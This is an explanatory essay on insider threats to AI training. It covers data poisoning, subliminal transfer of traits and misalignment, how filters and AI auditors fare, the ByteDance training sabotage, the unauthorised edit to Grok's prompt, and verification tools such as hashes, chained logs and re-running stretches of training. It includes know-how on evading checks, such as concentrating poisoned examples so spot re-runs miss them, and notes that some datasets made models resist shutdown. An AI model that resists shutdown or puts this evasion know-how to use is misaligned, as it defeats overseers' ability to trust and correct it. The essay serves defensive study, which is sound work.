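| 100,000 | 250 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 78% |
| 260,000,000 | 250 | 99.9% |

The last row roughly matches the training data of the 13-billion-parameter model, if its documents averaged 1,000 tokens. Reviewing a sample is almost useless in that case. It works very well for a fine-tuning dataset of 10,000 examples, provided the reviewer can recognize a bad example.

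Reviewers often won't recognise a bad example when they read it. If a reviewer recognises each one with probability $r$, the chance of catching none becomes about $(1 - rK/N)^n$. For $r = 0.2$ and a million examples, they would need to read about 60,000 to have a 95% chance of catching one. Even that assumes the chances are independent. A reviewer who doesn't know that a certain kind of text is harmful will miss all of it, however much they read.

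The arithmetic also holds only if someone other than the author draws the sample at random. If the author supplies the sample, or knows that reviewers look only at the beginning of the file, the reviewers may see only good examples from a bad dataset.

### A trait that passes through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model with a trait, such as an obsession with cats, produced unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. A student model was then trained only on this output, which did not mention cats. Afterwards the student sometimes had the same obsession, and might name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

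A reviewer of this dataset would have seen only numbers. No row contained a mistake, so more time, more reviewers or a larger sample would not have helped.

The effect often fails to appear, though. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. Draganov and colleagues note that it almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on output from GPT-4o. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a simple preference transferred to a meaningful degree in only one of four models, and a more complicated belief, that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer.

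The training method may matter as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Cloud and colleagues got reliable results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not publish the details of its method, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains those results.

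These conditions offer an AI company only limited protection. Companies train models on text written by other models, which may be closely related to the ones being trained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, lists synthetic data from other models among the sources of training data. Draganov and colleagues also found that preferences could pass between unrelated models when the text covered a broader range of subjects.

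Ye and colleagues found something similar with other kinds of surprising data. They searched for datasets that had a side effect on one small model, then trained five other models on each dataset. All five showed the same side effect for 72% of the datasets. That share was 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict and 84% for those whose effects every AI auditor had guessed.

Most of the subliminal experiments concern trivial preferences, such as favourite animals. But Cloud and colleagues also passed misalignment, a general tendency to behave badly, from one model to another, which would matter far more than gibberish after a trigger phrase. This result is closer to what a patient insider at an AI company might want, because the model would change broadly and no particular phrase in the data would reveal the change.

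The number of planted examples seems to matter more for some attacks than for others. Souly and colleagues found that a trigger needed the same number of examples regardless of the amount of clean data. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of a hidden preference depended on the share of planted examples rather than the number. This is probably because ordinary text never contains the trigger and so does little to counteract it, whereas almost any text can affect a general preference.

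If that is right, sampling can show a reviewer examples that carry a hidden preference, but it won't help the reviewer recognize them. If half the examples in a dataset carry the preference, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 500 of them, and the reviewer will approve them all.

### How well filters do

Draganov and colleagues tried several automatic filters on both sorts of data. One looked for unusually common words. Another used an AI judge to find suspicious themes in some of the data, then removed matching examples. Both caught every example with a crude trigger. On data that carried a hidden preference, they did no better than chance, flagging clean examples about as often as planted ones, or more often. Even a judge told exactly what to look for found less than 6% of the planted examples.

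*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text, and an AI judge, on planted examples in data from many contributors. Most combinations found none. The researchers scored the results with $F_1$, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged examples that were really planted, with recall $R$, the share of planted examples that the filter found:

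$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A perfect filter scores 1. The best one scored 0.378 and missed most of the planted examples.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used data that shifted a model's preferences towards pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. A keyword filter and an AI judge predicted none of these shifts. But human annotators and language models had already screened out references to the four subjects, leaving little for a keyword filter to find. Draganov and colleagues also filtered their data before testing it. The low detection rates partly reflect this filtering. They are a fair forecast for an attacker who screens the data in advance, but probably too pessimistic for a careless one.

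Wang and colleagues did better by looking inside the model. Their method needs no training:

1. They run the original model on the candidate data and record its internal activity, a long list of numbers $h_i$ for each example $i$.
2. They average these lists to get $\bar h$, a kind of summary of the dataset.
3. They ask the model test questions, such as its favourite animal, and add a multiple of the summary to its normal activity $a$, so that it becomes $a + \alpha \bar h$.
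4. If the answers change, they predict that training on the data would change them in the same direction.

The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each subject as its favourite.

| Subject | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

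The forecast got the direction right in three of four cases, but it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and was completely wrong about New York City. The researchers tried various values of $\alpha$ and reported the best result. A reviewer who did not know what the training would do would find it harder to choose a value. Every example in these datasets carried the hidden preference, and the researchers left mixtures of normal and planted examples for later work.

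### An AI auditor

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI auditor more freedom. It could read examples, ask for a summary of the whole dataset, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests. It then scored the risk from 0 to 10. The auditor examined each of eight harmful and five harmless datasets 20 times.

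| Study | Reviewer | What it was looking for | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draganov and colleagues | Word-frequency filter | Crude trigger | 100% | 0% |
| Draganov and colleagues | AI judge | Crude trigger | 100% | 6% |
| Draganov and colleagues | Word-frequency filter | Hidden preference | 4–5% | 3.6% |
| Draganov and colleagues | AI judge | Hidden preference | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
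| Egler and colleagues | AI auditor, examples only | Eight kinds of attack | 23.1% | 1% |
| Egler and colleagues | AI auditor, all tools | Eight kinds of attack | 56.2% | 1% |

The filters judged single examples, while the auditor judged whole datasets, so the percentages in the upper and lower rows are not directly comparable.

Reading the data was useful mainly because the auditor learned what to test. An auditor that only questioned the models detected 1.4% of the attacks. If it first noticed a possible trigger or code in the data, it could test that on the fine-tuned model. It had the most trouble with subliminal learning, where the data held no such clue. When it did flag one of these attacks, it often suspected the wrong thing.

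The 56.2% detection rate is shaky because the alarm threshold was based on only 100 audits of harmless datasets. The researchers set it so that no more than 1% of those audits exceeded it, so one or two unusual scores could move it a long way. At the 1% limit, the detection rate was 4.2% with every tool except the ability to run code, and 56.2% with that tool added. When the researchers allowed 5% false alarms, the two rates were almost equal, at 59.5% and 60.1%.

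Combining several audits seems to help. A single auditor that could only read examples and question the models caught 5.6% of attacks without any false alarms. When another auditor reviewed the findings of ten such audits and made the final decision, the rate rose to 49.4%. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and newer models might do considerably better.

False alarms are also more manageable in data review than in code review, because there are fewer items to check. If a training run used 300 datasets, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about three false alarms, few enough for a person to investigate each one. Some of the alarms in the experiment were arguably justified, because fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

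### What human reviewers can predict

Ye and colleagues collected 6,575 small datasets with surprising side effects, each containing about 150 questions and answers. They asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of them and say which of eight behaviours each would produce, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if living in the nineteenth century. Participants saw ten examples at first and could open the rest, which they did in 35% of trials. Four participants failed a simple attention check, which left 21 people and 168 predictions.

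The participants were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The guessing rate was that high because many datasets produced several of the eight behaviours, and any of them counted as correct. If only the intended behaviour counted, the participants were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They did worst on the datasets that also fooled the AI auditors, beating chance by only five percentage points.

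A frontier AI model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, or 57% if only the intended behaviour counted as correct. The higher figure overstates the model's ability because, when it did not name the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist shutdown, which was true of 67% of the datasets. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading any of the data, would have been right slightly more often than the human participants.

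The people did very poorly, but the task was artificial. The researchers had searched for datasets that people would not see through, and the participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each. A reviewer of an important dataset would spend longer on it and know its purpose.

In other ways the test was too easy. Participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and chose from a list of eight, whereas a real reviewer has no list and must first decide whether anything is wrong. The study included no harmless datasets, apart from any that lost their effect on retraining, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and the 63% is not a catch rate like those for code review.

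Braz and colleagues found that a couple of sentences about security made developers much better at spotting flaws in code. Similar advice would probably help readers of training data less. The developers could recognise an unsafe line once they thought to look for one, but the readers of training data were already looking for the side effect and still couldn't tell what it was.

### Searching and comparing whole datasets

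Reviewers of training data have some advantages over code reviewers. They don't have to rely on a sample, because a program can check all of the data. It can easily count a phrase that appears in 250 documents and nowhere else, which a person would struggle to find. The word-frequency filter found every crude trigger without any analysis of what the text meant.

An AI model can also summarise a dataset section by section and then summarise the summaries. Egler and colleagues found that this exposed an attack in which only 1% of the examples were bad. Their auditor typically took about 20 steps and could open only one example at a time. If it had spent every step reading a random example, it would have found no bad ones about 82% of the time, since $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$.

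Another option is to fine-tune a model with and without one part of the data and compare the results. *Chunky Post-Training* describes models that learned to correct false statements and then began to reject true ones as well. When the researchers left one dataset out of the mixture, the models rejected true statements less often and still rejected more than 90% of false ones. The researchers find it reassuring that many strange behaviours have identifiable causes in the data, which developers can in principle fix.

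Retraining a large model for every dataset would be too expensive, but a small model may be enough for a first check. Ye and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find datasets, and 82% of these had the same effect on a 14-billion-parameter model. Testing a dataset on a small model could catch many side effects before the real training run. It would miss more of the surprising ones, which transferred less often, and it can reveal only the behaviours that somebody thinks to test.

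Once someone has noticed a behaviour, they can also work backwards, using data attribution methods to estimate which training examples contributed most to a particular answer. Freund traced the xz backdoor in much the same way, starting from a symptom. A model with a secret trigger behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger, so reviewers may have no symptom to start from.

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker has to choose the examples first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the trained model with any method, including methods that didn't exist when the attacker acted. This gives the defender a real advantage over an outsider, but an insider may know which checks colleagues will run, or be the person who runs them.

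Companies already do some of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 says the company removed duplicates from the training data and filtered it using automatic classification. The card's assessment of whether the model behaves as intended also includes a review of the training data.

### Data with no more readable source

A dataset of numbers generated by a model with a hidden trait resembles the binary test files in xz, which came without a more readable source. In both cases, a reviewer cannot tell whether a file is harmful by reading it, many harmless files look the same, and the obvious person to ask is the one who added it.

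The dataset is harder to review than the xz test files for two reasons. Investigators could extract a program from the test files, but nobody can extract a sentence about cats from a list of numbers. The test files also needed a separate script, which gave investigators something else to find, while a harmful dataset needs no script because the company already intends to train on it.

But a dataset written by a model often has a more readable source, which consists of the model that produced it, the instructions it received and the filters applied to its output. The proposal by Lins and colleagues to store the commands that generate test files applies here too. In the basic subliminal experiment, one line of the teacher's instructions would have revealed the trait, because it told the teacher to be obsessed with cats. A reviewer could have read a million of the teacher's numbers without detecting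 it.

A colleague should be able to run the same model with the same instructions and check that the results match the submitted dataset. A written description of where the data came from is not enough, since Jia Tan also explained where the xz test files had come from. If randomness prevents an exact match, the colleague can train on the new copy and discard the submitted one. The contributor could then still influence the instructions, which people can read, but could not slip in examples that the instructions did not produce.

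*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes that subliminal learning also works when the teacher model acquired its trait through fine-tuning rather than from its instructions. The instructions would then look innocent, and a new copy of the data would carry the same trait. A reviewer would need to know how the teacher was trained, and perhaps which model wrote the teacher's own training data. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on whole datasets and on the finished model, because none of their filters reliably stopped a hidden preference.

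People also write some of the data, and a reviewer can't check that part by rerunning a program. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could join. A reviewer can still ask who wrote each part and compare one contributor's work with everyone else's. But like Collin, the reviewer would mostly be judging the contributor by how useful and ordinary their earlier work had been.

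## Changes made outside review at AI companies, and how training runs can be checked

A reviewer who approves a training dataset has checked only a file. An engineer then starts a job that is supposed to read that file, often on machines that several colleagues can log in to. At ByteDance in 2024, an intern interfered with colleagues' training runs. At xAI in 2025, someone bypassed the review process and changed a chatbot's instructions. The xAI case involved a prompt for a model already in use, not training, and neither case shows anyone implanting a hidden aim over years. Both are evidence about how easily one person can make a change that nobody approved.

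### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reports that the company also informed the intern's university and industry bodies. In a statement that Futurism quotes, ByteDance said the interference had affected a research project, but none of its commercial products or large models. It denied reports of more than $10 million in damage to a system with thousands of GPUs, the processors used to train AI.

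ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology, according to Xu's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (2024). The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) ("Start-up of Tian Keyu, the intern ByteDance fired, valued at $200 million; the two sides disagree about the poisoning").

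It is unclear whether the former intern, Tian Keyu, had to forfeit his wages in addition to paying the 500,000 yuan. Bloomberg read the ruling that way, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026) ("Former ByteDance intern Tian Keyu raises nearly $30 million"). But Tian said the 500,000 yuan equalled his three years of intern pay plus some legal costs, which suggests that it included the wages.

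In a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted interfering with another intern's jobs. He said he had intervened about five times over about ten days to stop or stall them, using a program he wrote with help from the model behind ChatGPT, and that the other intern had been stopping other people's jobs. Former colleagues responded with a document, which three of them signed by name, alleging that the sabotage lasted four months and affected two projects, the larger being a video generator called Goku. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to these allegations when 凤凰网科技 published them.

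The colleagues say they discovered the cause by accident on 30 July 2024. On one machine, someone had altered part of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training models, including the DataLoader, which reads training examples and passes them to the model. Only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in to it. The next day, they found more suspicious code in Tian's personal folder, some of it affecting gradients, which determine how each training step adjusts the model.

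If the colleagues are right, the sabotage, like the xz attack, changed a standard component. Jia Tan altered a copy of a supporting file that xz's reviewers had no reason to read. A colleague who read every line of Goku's own code would likewise not have seen a change to PyTorch's DataLoader on a single machine.

The colleagues also say that Tian took part in the meetings where they tried to work out what was wrong. They had many innocent explanations to rule out first, because an intermittent fault on a few machines out of many may come from the hardware, the data or the settings. This sabotage at least made training visibly go wrong. Someone who wanted a run to finish normally and produce a slightly different model would have given them much less to investigate.

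### Grok's prompt

A system prompt is text that a company gives a chatbot before the user's message. It can change the chatbot's behaviour at once, without any training. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions.

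In the statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that its existing review process for prompts "was circumvented". It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had done it. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources that February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

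xAI promised three fixes. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to an update of "an upstream code path" on the night of 7 July, which had brought old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone evaded review, so the incident does not test the second fix. It does test the other two:

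- **Publication.** Outsiders can comment on a published prompt, but they may not see instructions that another part of the system adds. xAI did publish later changes. Willison (2025) could point to the exact line it added in mid-July to stop Grok relying on earlier versions' stated beliefs.
- **Monitoring.** xAI noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, some hours after the update, and they continued into the afternoon.

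xAI's engineers experimented with removing instructions to find the cause. The lines they blamed included an instruction to understand a post's tone and reflect it, and another to reply "just like a human". A reviewer might well have approved both. The engineers could delete the lines once they had found them, but if the same fault had come from training, they would have had no line to delete and might have had to retrain the model.

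### What can change after approval

Even if reviewers have approved everything about a post-training run, the finished model can differ from what they approved in at least six ways.

| What reviewers approved | What could happen instead |
|---|---|
| Data files | The loading program skips, alters or adds examples |
| Mixing proportions | A small dataset gets far more weight than planned |
| Reward signal | The program that scores answers favours a different behaviour |
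| Settings | The run makes larger adjustments or lasts longer |
| Code | One machine uses an altered copy of a standard tool |
| Saved checkpoint | Someone trains the model further, or releases another copy |

Mixing proportions are easy to overlook because changing them leaves every data file intact. If a run reads $T$ examples in total, and a dataset of $n$ examples makes up a share $w$ of them, the model sees each example in that dataset on average

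$$r = \frac{wT}{n}$$

times. In a run of a million examples, a dataset of 1,000 with a share of 0.1% appears once. If someone raises the share to 2%, the model sees each example 20 times. A reviewer who had accepted a few odd examples as harmless at the first setting might have objected at the second.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring program or another model rates them, and training uses those ratings as a reward signal to make highly rated answers more likely. Most of the text the model learns from is generated during the run, so reviewers can't approve it in advance. They can approve the tasks and the scoring rules, but a one-line change to those rules could affect millions of answers.

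Tian's former colleagues also allege that he invited the team to test an image generator he was training, but had replaced its checkpoint (the saved copy of a model's parameters) with that of PixArt, a publicly available model. They say he also had the system add the word "City" to every request, so that anyone who tried the same request on PixArt would get a different picture. These claims are unproven and come from one side of a bitter dispute. But anyone who controls which file the test system loads can substitute a checkpoint, even without skill in training models.

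All six resemble the gap between xz's release archive and its version history. But both of those contained source files, and anyone who knew where to look could compare the altered build-to-host.m4 with the original. No program can list the differences between an approved dataset and a finished model in this way, because the dataset is text and the model is several billion numbers. A checker has to examine the process that turned one into the other.

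### Fingerprints, logs and signatures

The cheapest check is a digital fingerprint. A hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short number, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same number. When reviewers approve a dataset $D$, they record $H(D)$. The training system calculates the fingerprint again before it starts, and refuses to run if

$$H(D_{\text{read}}) \neq H(D_{\text{approved}}).$$

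The same method works for the code, settings, scoring program and starting checkpoint. It could be the training equivalent of building software from its version history, provided the company lets only an automated service start important runs and gives it only approved files.

A fingerprint can reveal changes only in the data or software it covers. If the colleagues' account of ByteDance is right, a fingerprint of the stored dataset might still have matched, because the alteration was in the program that read the dataset. A fingerprint of all the software on each machine would have exposed the change. An engineer with full control of the machine could also alter the program that does the checking, so someone else has to control that program.

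A company also needs a record of what happened during the run. One common design links the entries in a log. If $e_t$ is the new entry and $h_{t-1}$ the fingerprint of everything before it, the next fingerprint is

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, e_t).$$

Anyone who changes an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If another team holds a recent copy of $h_t$, the operator cannot rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. The operator can still omit entries or record false ones, so the machines should write the log automatically. Useful entries would include each login, each change of settings and a fingerprint of every batch of examples as the model receives it. Login records helped ByteDance's team identify a suspect, but only after someone had found the altered code by chance.

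Finally, the company can sign the finished model and set its servers to reject unsigned ones, which guards against a swapped checkpoint. Like Jia Tan's signature on xz, the signature confirms who approved the file but not what training put into it.

### Running part of the training again

A colleague who distrusts the log can repeat part of the training run. Training systems already save checkpoints at intervals in case a machine fails. The colleague starts from one checkpoint, runs the approved code on the approved data until the point where the next was saved, and compares the result with that saved checkpoint. They should wait until the run has ended to choose which stretches to repeat, so that nobody can use the approved code and data only in the stretches that will be checked.

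If a run has $S$ stretches, someone tampered with $b$ of them and the colleague repeats $k$ at random, the chance that they repeat at least one bad stretch is approximately

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{b}{S}\right)^k.$$

Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the colleague repeats ten of them, using about 1% of the original compute. If an attacker slipped one poisoned example into each of 250 stretches, the colleague has a 94% chance of repeating at least one poisoned stretch, compared with 1% if all 250 examples were in a single stretch. Concentrating the examples is therefore safer for the attacker, although it might make them easier to spot in other ways, such as through a sudden jump in the model's error.

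The colleague must also use a clean copy of the software. If they repeat the work on a machine with the same altered DataLoader, the results will match. Similarly, two people who built the same Debian package from the bad xz archive would both have got the backdoor.

### Why the results seldom match exactly

Repeating a stretch is most useful if an honest repeat gives exactly the same numbers. With software, developers can often arrange this. With training, it is much harder, partly because computers round numbers. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic,

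$$(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16} = 0, \quad\text{but}\quad (10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1.$$

Two runs of the same training can produce different results because the order in which a computer adds numbers can slightly change the total. A training run adds enormous quantities of numbers across many processors, which may not finish in the same order twice, and different kinds of processor divide up the work differently. The differences are tiny at first, but they grow because each training step builds on the last. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because a tiny difference can change one word of an answer, and from then on the two runs learn from different text.

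Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training. Otherwise the checker has to accept any result within some tolerance of the saved one, and a small attack may change the result by less than that. The 250 poisoned documents were such a small share of the training text for Souly and colleagues' largest model that a checker could not rely on being able to distinguish their effect from ordinary rounding noise.

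Cost is the other obstacle. A volunteer can rebuild xz on a laptop in minutes, but repeating a whole training run costs as much as the original, and an outsider would need the company's data and a large number of its processors. Even saving the checkpoints is expensive. A full checkpoint stores each parameter and the two running averages that the usual training method keeps for it. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a model with 100 billion parameters takes 1.2 terabytes, and a thousand of them take 1.2 petabytes.

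### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for ways to check a developer's account of a training run that take less computation. They define a "proof of training data" as any procedure that can convince a checker which data produced a model. The developer hands over a transcript of the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and commits in advance to the random number that sets the order of the data. The checker can then rerun selected stretches of the training, or use a quicker test based on models' tendency to briefly memorize data they have just been trained on.

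A model usually fits examples it has just read a little better than similar ones it has not read. Let $L(d, W)$ be the error on example $d$ of a model with parameters $W$, and let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be the checkpoints before and after stretch $i$. The improvement on that example is

$$\Delta_i(d) = L(d, W_{i-1}) - L(d, W_i).$$

If the developer used $d$ in that stretch, $\Delta_i(d)$ should tend to be higher than for comparable examples outside the training data. Measuring the error takes far less computing than training, so the checker can test many stretches. Choi and colleagues reported that their methods together caught a wide range of faked transcripts, including every attack then known from earlier work.

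The memory test can reveal that a developer listed data and did not use it, but a patient insider would more likely use everything on the list and add a few hundred unlisted examples. The checker has no copy of those examples to test, and would have to repeat the right stretch of training and notice a small discrepancy.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh later addressed the rounding problem directly in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). They did the calculations at higher precision than they needed, rounded the results, and recorded which way the first machine had rounded the close cases so that a second machine could do the same. This reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia processor. With an exact match, the checker needs no tolerance for rounding differences, and repeating a stretch of training would reveal even one example added to it.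 But their largest model had 117 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the 13 billion in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

Another approach is to produce a cryptographic proof that each training step followed the rules. A checker can verify the proof without seeing the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 10 million parameters, which is far too slow for a large language model.

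None of these methods evaluates the data itself. If reviewers approved a dataset with a hidden side effect, a genuine proof would still confirm that the company trained on exactly what they had approved.

### Who has to approve a change

Leading developers have published more about preventing theft of their models than about who must approve a change to training. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its new controls included two-party authorisation for access to model weights, the parameters of a trained model (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). This makes it harder for one employee to copy a model, but doesn't necessarily stop that employee from changing a dataset or a scoring rule alone. xAI's promise after the May incident is closer to a two-person rule for changes, but it covered prompts rather than training.

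Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In May 2025, the company narrowed its commitment to protect against insiders under the security standard it used at the time. The standard covered threats from employees without access to the systems that process model weights, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who had such access or could request temporary access. Engineers who run training jobs would normally be in the excluded group.

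Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version requires Anthropic's security to protect against insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which is about models that secretly serve one person's interests, similarly proposes that developers trust nobody with access to training systems by default, including executives. This is sensible, because an executive who can order an engineer to skip review can get around it without any technical skill.

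*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists "comprehensive records of critical AI development activities" among the goals for the new policy. Such records could serve as the logs needed to check training runs, if they include each run's data and settings and the people who carry out the run cannot edit the records.

Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports, and outside experts review some of them with few or no redactions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers what access those reviewers get. Even an unredacted report is the company's own description of its work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

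Assessors' chances of finding a problem depend heavily on what they can inspect. Policy Gradients describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Only teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The team that could only query the model failed, and most outside auditors have the same restriction. To confirm that a training run followed its approval, an assessor would also need the fingerprints, the logs, some checkpoints and enough computing power to repeat a few segments of the run.

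A written rule is also weak evidence that a control works. xAI had a review process for prompts in May 2025, and one person got around it. A company could test its controls by asking its security staff to slip harmless, marked changes into real training jobs, such as an extra file or an altered mixing proportion, and counting how many get through. By the same arithmetic as for the hypocrite commits, 59 blocked attempts in a row would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar attempts succeed. Linux maintainers never agreed to such a test, but an AI company can tell its employees that tests will happen, disclose each one before the model is released, and run dozens in a week if the checks are automatic.

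### Known employees, unknown volunteers

Unlike the xz project, ByteDance knew the identity of the person responsible, so it could fire the intern, tell his university and take him to court. Legal penalties can be much harsher than they were in his case. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) ("Verdict in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model") reports that an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and had to pay his company about 204,000 yuan.

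Vetting and the threat of prison probably deter angry or greedy employees better than anything an open-source project can do. Like identity checks for volunteers, they are less likely to stop a foreign agent or someone being blackmailed. Exposure also doesn't always end a career. By October 2026, investors had put nearly $30 million into Tian's new AI company, valuing it at $200 million.

Employees also start with far more access than open-source contributors. Jia Tan worked on xz for about a year before merging changes directly, and longer before packaging a release. An intern at ByteDance could log in to a machine that colleagues used for training. New staff need this kind of access to do their work, and making every researcher wait a year for it would be impractical. Companies can more easily limit what one person can change alone, and deny the people who write the data access to the systems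 that check it.

Outsiders can investigate an open-source project and publish what they find, a protection that a company lacks. Freund did not work on xz and had no reason to spare Jia Tan's feelings. A worried employee at a company usually has to raise the matter with managers, who may have approved the work or want to release the model on time. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026, claiming that it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns. Colleagues who believe the claim may be slower to speak up, whatever the court decides.

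Outsiders noticed Grok's strange replies within a day, because Grok posted them in public under unrelated questions. Users of a model with a secret trigger might never see anything odd. If they did, they could not trace the cause as Freund did, because the training data, logs and earlier checkpoints would be inside the company.
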